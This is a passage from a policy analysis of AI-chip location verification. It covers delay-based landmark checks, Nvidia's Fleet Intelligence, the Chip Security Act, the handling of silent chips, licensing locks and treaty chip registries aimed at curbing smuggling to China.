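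This works less well at vacuum speed. The limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 kilometers, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, so the test could not show that the chip was outside China. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem because the reply would be much faster.

Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is the more cautious choice against a state, which might be able to send them by radio or satellite for part of the way. It also bases the limit on physics alone, with no assumption about the route. But IAPS's experiments with real reply times suggested that this choice would fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time. Building more landmarks close to the chips would fix this.

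The number of landmarks needed depends on the distance to the nearest border. IAPS expects a few per continent or region to be enough in most of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because China and Russia are far away. Parts of East and Southeast Asia need about one for each large city. Taiwan is harder still because it is about 130 kilometers from mainland China at the closest point. A landmark on Taiwan's nearest coast would need a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to exclude the mainland, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

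### How accurately it can locate a chip

Using several landmarks can narrow the area where a chip might be. Suppose a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore in 10 milliseconds and to one in Bangkok in 6. Because the signals can't travel faster than light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore and 900 of Bangkok. It could be in Bangkok or southern Thailand, but not in Singapore or Jakarta, which are both more than 900 kilometers from Bangkok.

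Engineers can get a more precise estimate by calibrating the system. Landmarks measure the delays between one another, and because their positions are known, this shows how far signals usually travel in a given time on the local network. The unsigned outline suggests using a curve that about 95% of the measured distances fall below. Estimates from this curve are much tighter than the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum, but they can be wrong, since about one measurement in 20 lies beyond the curve. They are therefore good evidence of a chip's location, but weaker than a reply fast enough to place the chip using the speed-of-light limit alone, which is close to proof.

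The best published accuracy figures rely on calibration:

- In Europe, researchers located computers with a median error under 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks, according to the unsigned outline.
- Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, report a location within 100 kilometers for a large part of the area they tested. They focused on the United States, with about 450 landmarks.
- CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

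Using the physical limit can give a much worse result when landmarks are far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measured reply times between a rented cloud machine and 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, because even the most useful landmark had a reply time of over 20 milliseconds. The test still rejected 9 of 11 decoy data centers in other parts of the world. It also found that landmark locations need to be checked, since one landmark had an impossibly fast reply time, evidently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

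None of these figures comes from the H100 prototype. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's landmarks were ordinary servers rented through Google's cloud service. The demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it provides little evidence of how precisely a full network could locate one in Johor or Bangkok.

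An error of 100 kilometers is usually acceptable for export controls, which only require knowing which country the chip is in, but it may be too large near a border. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore in 1 millisecond could be in Singapore, in Malaysia's Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam. Verifying a treaty might require knowing which building the chip is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to the chip could give a very precise location. Even with signals traveling at the speed of light, placing a chip within 1 kilometer would require a reply in under 7 millionths of a second, so the landmark would have to be on or near the site and the chip would have to reply almost instantly.

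The same paper describes a more private version, in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This would suit owners who do not want to reveal where their data centers are, but it requires much more trust in the chip.

### What the system needs

Most of the hardware needed already exists. According to IAPS, Nvidia's H100 has a security processor and other protected components that could probably hold the key and sign replies, and AMD's chips likely have something similar. The manufacturer would need to write new firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he did not think this would be much work for Nvidia.

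An AI chip usually has no direct internet connection, so an ordinary processor in the same server would pass messages between the chip and the landmarks. The design must prevent this processor from copying the key or signing messages itself. The data center would also have to open its firewall to the landmarks, because companies normally block unsolicited messages from outside.

The landmarks can be standard servers, but they need a direct, fast connection and good protection against intruders. Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be, since a reply that places a chip in Thailand is suspicious if the chip was sold to a company in Texas but not if it was sold to a Thai one. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making a single body responsible for keeping track of this, even when a chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted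 third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Published cost estimates are low compared with the value of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark range matches the estimate in Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. At the top of that range, a year of operation would cost a little more than Hao Global's first order of 480 chips.

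IAPS's 2024 paper gave a more optimistic estimate, that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to catch smugglers and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The later figures are probably safer for planning, but they cover only the firmware and servers. Following up on suspicious results would cost extra. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

False alarms could account for much of that extra work. If 1% of 100,000 chips that had not been smuggled failed a check, investigators would have 1,000 failures to explain, and the United States has only a handful of export control officers in Asia. A bad connection tends to affect every chip in a building, so the failures might come from a few sites, which may lighten the burden. The unsigned outline suggests comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the failures persist. *Hardware-Enabled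 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists false alarms as an open research question, along with accuracy near restricted countries and whether the system can handle millions of chips.

The chip also has to be switched on and connected to the internet, so landmarks can't be used to locate chips in a shipping crate or a warehouse, which is where most of the diversion described in the court cases took place.

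### Satellite positioning and video

GPS is an alternative that can give a position to within 3 to 100 meters, but its signals are weak and often do not reach the inside of a data center. Civilian GPS signals are also easy to fake because they are unencrypted. IAPS recounts that one team of researchers built a device that fakes the signals for about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

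A more basic problem with GPS is that the receiver works out its own position and then reports it, so the inspector has to trust equipment that the owner controls. With landmarks, the inspector measures the delay on their own clock. Newer satellite signals carry a digital signature that makes them harder to fake. The unsigned outline suggests using these signals as a supplement near borders, which would require the data center to install an antenna.

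Unlike a delay measurement, a live video walkthrough can show a particular rack in a particular building, and it works for chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain server or hold up a code, to make it harder to substitute a fake feed. But a serial number on camera could be a sticker on an empty box. The thousands of dummy servers in the Super Micro case might have passed a video inspection, but they would have failed a delay-based check because they could not have signed a landmark's random number.

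| Method | Precision | Proves the chip's identity? | Works for chips in storage? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay-based verification | About 10–1,000 km | Yes, if the key is safe | No | Needs nearby landmarks |
| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 m | No | No | Easy to fake, weak signal indoors |
| Video inspection | A room or rack | Only through labels | Yes | Staged scenes and synthetic video |
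| On-site inspection | A room or rack | Yes, if inspectors test the chips | Yes | Labor and access |

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification as highly effective and not invasive, and video inspection as moderately effective. They recommend using landmarks for routine checks, and sending auditors or asking for video when something looks wrong. After comparing the options, CSET similarly considers landmarks backed by physical inspections the most robust approach, but argues that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than stop them.

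### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and telemetry (data that servers report about themselves) to judge whether chips are at authorized locations. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's technology measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs and will reportedly appear on Blackwell chips first.

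Fleet Intelligence was originally optional. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. It did not give a start date, according to Voltgrid News. The company said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that customers could use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free.

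Nvidia had been moving in this direction in Southeast Asia, where an earlier rule required cloud providers to join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw the November announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress over reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China.

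Nvidia is the only source for the figure of 100,000 chips and for the claim that the tool can verify where they are. Even if both are right, 100,000 chips is less than 4% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in 2024 alone. Most of the customers whose chips are already covered volunteered, and smugglers would be the least likely to do so.

The November requirement addresses this only for buyers that are foreign cloud companies, so it would not have applied to Hao Global or EarthMade. It would have covered Megaspeed and might have quickly established where that company's 50,000 missing chips were.

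Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. It sells the chips, runs the servers that measure the delays, and loses a customer if the results look bad. After the dispute over its count of Megaspeed's chips, a treaty partner would have little reason to accept Nvidia's word about chips in the United States or chips that an important customer owned elsewhere. Independent landmarks, which CSET recommends, would help, and so would letting outsiders test the tool.

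### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. The original text, as archived in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before a company exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

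Companies with export licences would also have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Within a year it would have to study further mechanisms, such as ways to check what a chip is computing, and it could require them later.

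The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be delay-based verification, periodic on-site audits or, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), statements from the companies themselves.

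The act could therefore become law without anyone building a landmark. Rehman reads the bill as letting Commerce choose the method, while Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would choose. The provision tells Commerce to impose the requirement, so the department could presumably pick one method or leave the choice open. CSET favors starting with a flexible rule and letting BIS settle on a method after a testing period.

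Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that a "periodic" audit gives the owner time to move chips in or out if the date is predictable. The text does not require inspections to be random or at short notice.

The main provision also applies to chips that companies export or transfer, so it seems to leave out chips already in foreign data centers until someone moves them. That would exempt most of the existing stock at first, including chips already smuggled into China.

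### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

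Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account is not neutral. But Nvidia's later announcement supports it, since the company can hardly run location checks on 100,000 chips if they are infeasible. It is fairer to criticize the checks as untested. Nobody has published results from a network of millions of chips, and a method that works for willing customers could do worse with unwilling ones.

A stronger objection to the 2025 version was its 180-day deadline, since a major change to a chip's design can take two to three years. Supporters reply that existing chips already have the necessary key, so new firmware is enough. IAPS estimated that this work could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The revised deadline of one year fits that estimate and leaves some room for delay.

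Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little by itself. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or part of a training cluster that a Chinese company controls through an intermediary. This is a good argument against relying on location to enforce the rules on remote use, but it matters less for smuggled hardware, because smugglers have to hide where the chips are.

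Some data centers are cut off from the internet for security, so landmarks cannot reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the option of on-site audits is meant to protect such sites. This is reasonable for an honest company or an American ally. Under a treaty, though, a state could claim that a suspicious site was offline for security, and only an inspection would show what was in it.

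### Is it safe for customers?

Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches" and "backdoors" in its chips, meaning hidden ways to turn them off or take control of them. It worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American hardware. This worry has some basis, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, including supposed location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

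Delay-based verification needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, which reveals nothing about the customer's data or models. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The clause should prevent Commerce from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but it does not ban them, so the paper slightly overstates it in saying that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

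New firmware that accepts outside messages could still contain mistakes that an attacker might exploit, and the 2025 text itself directed Commerce to examine whether further mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. Some proposals go further than the bill. IAPS, for example, discusses slowing or disabling chips that fail to prove their location, which would effectively be a kill switch. Customers may reasonably suspect that a government would be tempted to add this once the location checks were in place.

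The commercial risk is that buyers turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. This risk is probably small as long as American chips are scarce and much better than Chinese ones. Chinese buyers are willing to pay double for smuggled American chips, which suggests that both conditions still hold.

### The defense bill

Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which almost always becomes law. In July 2026 the act was reportedly in the manager's amendment to the Senate version, a package of changes that the bill's leaders proposed together (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

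In mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on 3 December. Negotiators were due to release the final text that month, so the wording could still change. If the president signs a bill containing the committee's deadline by the end of the year, Commerce will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

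## What location verification misses

A chip that is switched off, in transit or disconnected from the internet can't respond to a landmark server. The system can list the chips that have stopped responding, but it can't locate them. Most diverted chips will be on that list, along with chips that are broken, in storage or having network trouble.

Location verification misses the whole period between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald write. Company-1's servers, for example, may never have been online before they allegedly went to China.

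### Why silence is still evidence

A chip's failure to reply is informative if the rules make its owner responsible for getting it to reply. An honest owner can usually bring the chip back online or show that it is broken, but a company that has sent its chips to China can't.

IAPS says a chip should be investigated if it never reports, stops reporting, or appears to be somewhere implausible, such as the middle of an ocean. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time is weaker evidence that it has moved, because the data center may only have changed its internet connection. If a chip is silent, investigators would at least know its recorded buyer and, if it had ever replied, roughly where and when it last did. In most of the American cases, agents knew less than that before someone tipped them off.

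Location verification needs one deadline for a chip's first reply after delivery and another for later replies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS ask exporters or users to run the check periodically, which leaves both deadlines unspecified. The first deadline matters more for smuggling. If it is too short, it will flag honest companies whose data centers are still waiting for power, and if it is too long, smugglers will have more time before a missing chip is noticed.

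Location verification can flag a server that never replies as overdue only if the first reply has a deadline. If that deadline had been 90 days after delivery, first replies from the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China by mid-May 2025 would all have been overdue by mid-August, about four months before the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's warehouse.

### False alarms among 100,000 chips

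Suppose the network covers 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 500 of them, all now silent. In a given week, 1% of the other 99,500, or 995 chips, are also silent for innocent reasons, such as a power cut or maintenance. Of the 1,495 silent chips, about a third have been diverted.

Waiting makes the list more useful, but how much more depends on how long innocent outages last:

| Chips silent for | Innocent | Diverted | Share diverted |
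| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 995 | 500 | 33% |
| Two weeks, if each week's outages are independent | 10 | 500 | 98% |
| Four weeks, if 200 of the 995 are long-term outages | 200 | 500 | 71% |

The last row is more realistic than the second because a chip that is broken or in storage this week will probably still be silent next week. Some chips also fail permanently. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, 450 of the 100,000 chips would fail each year, nearly as many as smugglers had diverted. At the failure rate Meta reported, about 6,000 would fail, though some of those might be repairable. A company could therefore pass off a few hundred missing chips as failures unless it had to hand over the failed chips.

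Silent chips are also harder to notice when they are spread across many customers. Five hundred chips would fill about 63 servers. If they all came from one customer's order, that customer would stand out immediately, which is why IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper. One silent server at each of 63 large customers would look like ordinary downtime.

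A worldwide system would have a much longer list of silent chips. Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million leading AI chips, so if 1% were silent in an average week, the list would have roughly 200,000. The 13,000 B200s that a covert program might need would add only 6% to that. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, they would make up about a quarter of the chips still silent after four weeks.

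### Who follows up

Investigators could learn that something was wrong without looking into every silent chip. A random sample of ten from the one-week list of 1,495 would have a 98% chance of including at least one diverted chip. Accounting for all 500 diverted chips would take far more work, and some of the recorded owners would be front companies with nobody left to question.

One way to follow up is to ask the owner to send in the chip, as in Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This would suit chips that don't respond to location checks, since a chip can be sent in without being switched on. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. The offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest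 starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

It is less clear who would have to act on the list. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act would have made exporters report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, but a week of silence from a chip might not qualify. NVIDIA says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment, but McGuire (2026) argues in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the December hearings showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

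McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centers. A location system already running would have provided some of that information, if both Nvidia and the government could see the results.

If a suspected state's own declared chips stopped reporting their location, the other parties to a treaty could at least demand an explanation from its government. But if a front company in a third country had bought the chips, the parties would know that some were missing but not which state had them.

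### Assumptions that a state could attack

So far, the only way to defeat the check has been to keep a chip offline. A more ambitious adversary could try to fake a chip's location. IAPS classifies adversaries by their resources and by how much they fear discovery. It thinks exceptionally secure hardware or software is needed against "covertly adversarial" actors, such as shell companies, and provably secure systems are needed against "openly adversarial" ones, such as rogue states that don't mind being caught. A state running a covert program would have the resources of the second group but fear discovery even more than the first. That fear gives the system some protection, because a failed attack could expose the program.

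Delay-based verification depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and proposes identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead. Its prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but such tests can't show how often the method would confuse two chips among millions. Somebody would also have to record every chip's fingerprint before the method could be used widely. Most smugglers would have no reason to attempt key extraction when they can leave a chip offline, but a state has the laboratories to try it.

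Avellar and Grunewald point out that an adversary controlling a landmark server could also falsify its measurements. They suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a central registry of where each chip should be, so that one false result would conflict with other evidence. The servers would cost a few million dollars a year, plus the cost of keeping the registry current. A smuggler would have to break into a guarded server, but a state might be able to pressure the company that hosts it. Treaty partners could each run their own landmarks, which would roughly double a fairly small cost.

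Location verification also assumes that the chip's replies travel over an ordinary network. Heritage Foundation argues that attackers can only add delay, which makes the area where the chip could be suspiciously large. This is true when the system calculates distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. But systems calibrated on normal internet traffic assume slower signals, and Avellar and Grunewald note that an unusually fast connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. Designers can avoid this by using the vacuum limit, but they then need more landmarks or must accept that more compliant chips will fail the check. Smugglers mostly have to use commercial connections, while some states control their national networks.

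Finally, the check assumes the chip is where its signature is made. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that attestation alone proves nothing about a machine's physical location, and tries to link the two by combining network delays with measurements of how the particular chip behaves. Inspectors could also test a running chip in person, which takes staff time, or manufacturers could seal the chip and its security processor in a tamper-resistant unit, which requires new hardware. A smuggler has to resell working servers and would gain little from tampering with them, but a state could accept losing some chips while it experimented.

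Today's hardware may not be secure enough against a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so new chips could be needed. It rates location tracking by reply time as highly feasible but two to four years away, whereas IAPS thought new firmware could take as little as six months. Both estimates could be right, since six months might produce a version that catches careless smugglers, while a version that a treaty partner could rely on would take longer.

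### Chips outside the system

Location verification would cover chips already in use only if their owners cooperated. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes Nvidia's feature as a software update that customers could choose to install. The holder of a smuggled server would have no reason to install it. Nvidia could refuse to support chips without the update, but that would put little added pressure on these holders because Nvidia already refuses to support smuggled chips.

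The feature also uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, which Nvidia first offered on the H100, so it would probably not cover the A100s now reaching the secondhand market.

The Chip Security Act would also miss new chips that, on paper, stay in the United States. Lenovo's first sale to Hao Global was supposedly domestic, so nobody would have expected those 480 chips to report from abroad. McGuire adds that US rules don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, such as the server maker Aivres. A treaty would have to cover chips in their home country as well.

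A landmark also can't verify a chip whose maker hasn't issued it a certificate, and Huawei has no obvious reason to join an American scheme. This gap matters little for smuggling, because smugglers' customers want Nvidia hardware, but it matters if a state uses domestic chips for its covert program. Even if Chinese makers joined under a treaty, the other parties would worry that the Chinese government could pressure those companies over the certificates, and China would worry that the US government could do the same to Nvidia.

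### Chips that stop working unless they report

Some proposals would have a chip slow down or shut off if it can't prove where it is. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printers that reject ink cartridges sold for another part of the world. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists a related mechanism, offline licensing, as a way to enforce restrictions on users or locations. A licence allows a chip to do a certain amount of processing before the owner has to renew the licence. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, so a brief outage does no harm.

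Newsroom America reports that Representative Foster plans a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

A lock that stops a chip when its licence runs out could limit a covert program much more than a location check could. If each licence allowed 30 days of work, a program that diverted 29,000 H100s with fresh licences would complete only 30% of its 100-day training run before the chips stopped. It would need about 97,000 H100s to finish on the first licence, or more than 400,000 if each licence allowed only a week.

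This works only if the lock isn't broken, and a state could spend as long as it liked trying to break it in its own laboratories. A typical commercial smuggler couldn't do that, and would lose most of its customers if the chips stopped working after a month. Locks would therefore probably hurt the black market more than a state with a strong hardware program, although that state would also find fewer working chips for sale.

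The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that locks would give attackers a way to disable American chips everywhere. If those chips supported health care or critical infrastructure, a shutdown could put lives at risk. Older chips might keep this weakness for years.

The main precedent for mandatory chip licensing is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government access to them. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison is imperfect because Clipper was designed to expose private conversations, whereas a licence only needs to control whether a chip runs. But Clipper's history is a good reason to doubt official assurances that a mandatory control is secure, and a flaw in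 a licensing system could affect millions of chips at once.

Deciding who controls renewals would be even harder under a treaty. If the United States issued the licences, it could shut down other countries' data centers during a dispute. If both sides had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's data centers. Longer licences would reduce this threat but give a cheating state more time to use diverted chips.

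*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), in which a secure processor enforces rules on what a chip may do. If the other parties could trust that nobody had tampered with the processor, they would have much less need to know where the chip was. The processor could also run location checks, which by the paper's estimate engineers could add in under a year once the rest of the design existed.

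### Finding out sooner

Inspectors can learn little from location checks about a site whose chips never connect. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country. Finding a hidden data center would likewise take intelligence from other sources.

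The checks could still reveal much sooner that chips are missing. In the EarthMade case, authorities arrested the owner about two years after his last alleged shipment. With a 90-day deadline for the first reply and 30 days for follow-up, officials would know after about four months that the chips were unaccounted for and who had bought them.

Discovery after four months may come too late to stop a training run. If a covert program took 60 days from delivery to move and install its chips, a 100-day run would be 60% complete by then. Cutting the first deadline to 30 days would move discovery to about the day training began, but many additional honest companies would have to explain why their chips were still in boxes.

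## Chip registries under a treaty compared with one country's export controls

Every check on a chip's location depends on a list of which chips exist and who should have them. No government has a complete list today. US export controls produce records of what exporters said they shipped, and a seller has few duties once its customer resells the chip. A registry under a treaty would record every covered chip from the factory to its destruction, regardless of who made it or where it went. This would make diversion much easier to notice, although a state planning to cheat would maintain some of the records itself.

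### The rule of 19 November 2026

A licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the requirement to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries. The exemption for buyers with American headquarters also covers buyers if only their ultimate parent company is American, but the exporter must report the transaction.

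The rule also covers data centers anywhere in the world that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

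According to Morrison Foerster, the new limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centers that operate as one system count together. Those already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The headquarters exemption looks like a weak point. Four of the five American prosecutions described earlier involve companies in the United States that bought chips, some of them tiny. A similar company might qualify for the exemption if it said it was opening its own data center in Johor. The exporter's report would give BIS a record of the sale, which it never had for Lenovo's first sale to Hao Global, but BIS would not have to approve the sale first.

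Other buyers need BIS's approval, and BIS has few staff to verify their claims. In 2021 it made about 1,000 end-use checks across all the goods it controls, only about a tenth of them before issuing a licence, according to CNAS. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). BIS's requested budget for 2027 is about twice what CNAS's figures imply for 2023, which should pay for many more checks.

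The Commerce Department has meanwhile relied on punishment. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising penalties alongside a slowdown in government training and outreach, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds that the department is engaging less with industry. The small resellers that smugglers often use are less likely than large exporters to hire lawyers to help them follow the rules, so with less outreach they may be getting worse at spotting suspicious customers as fines rise.

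A single government can also tighten or loosen its export controls very quickly. In January, BIS eased its review of H200 sales to China. The November rule took effect three days after BIS made it public, and BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the rule appeared as President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi in China, and after reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored smuggling. This speed is useful when smugglers find a new route, but a state planning a covert program could also wait for the next relaxation and stock up on chips.

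### A transit state without the records

AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of importers. On 1 December he asked parliament how Washington expected his officials to enforce the new rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

BIS could probably supply much of that list, because exporters file the details of every shipment. Avellar and Grunewald note that US agencies keep these filings confidential for commercial and national-security reasons. In a smuggling case, the recipient declared in the filing may also be fictitious or a front. Malaysian officials could visit the recipient's address and tell BIS whether anyone there had a data center, but only if BIS shared the address with them.

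Malaysia also has a lot to lose from strict enforcement. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said Malaysia will accept American conditions on chips that American companies produce there, but will not stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His government has told data centers to follow the new US rules and avoid the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. It wants to keep both American suppliers and Chinese investors. Chip smuggling to China also does Malaysia little obvious harm.

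The November rule is meant to change this calculation with threats. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia therefore has a good reason to act on smuggling that Washington already knows about, but less reason to look for more, since Washington could treat each new case as evidence of tolerance.

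### Counting chips at the factory

The first proposals for an international registry come from research on limiting AI training. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed monitoring the chip supply chain so nobody could escape detection by collecting untracked chips. Chips would also save occasional snapshots of the models they were training for inspectors to examine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require new chips to be tracked from the factory until their owners installed them in declared facilities.

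Counting is easiest at the factory because few factories make advanced AI chips, while thousands of companies buy and resell them. Inspectors would compare what goes in with what comes out:

chips started = working chips shipped + rejects + change in stock

Rejected chips are the hardest for a registry to account for. An H100's piece of silicon, or die, measures about 814 square millimeters, so about 63 fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, and 60,000 wafers would hold about 3.8 million. If 30% of those dies were faulty and the factory reported 31%, about 38,000 working dies would be missing from the records. That is more than the 29,000 H100s a covert program might need, and a difference of one percentage point could easily pass as normal variation. Inspectors would therefore have to observe the tests or keep the rejected dies.

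Counting memory separately would make this kind of cheating harder. An 80-gigabyte H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Somebody who hid 38,000 dies would also need 190,000 stacks and a packaging plant to join them together. A cheating state could control one of these steps, but it would usually need help from companies in several countries to falsify records at all of them.

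US rules already require a small part of this accounting. Avellar and Grunewald write that chip factories must send BIS quarterly reports about certain design customers, and that the November rule leaves some foreign designers fewer ways to show that their chips are not controlled. Neither measure gives BIS a count of Nvidia's own chips.

### Recording who holds each chip

Each chip that passes its tests would need an identity. A signing key inside the chip can identify it while it is running, and a hard-to-copy mark can identify it when it is broken or in a box. The registry should list individual chips rather than servers, because owners can take a server apart.

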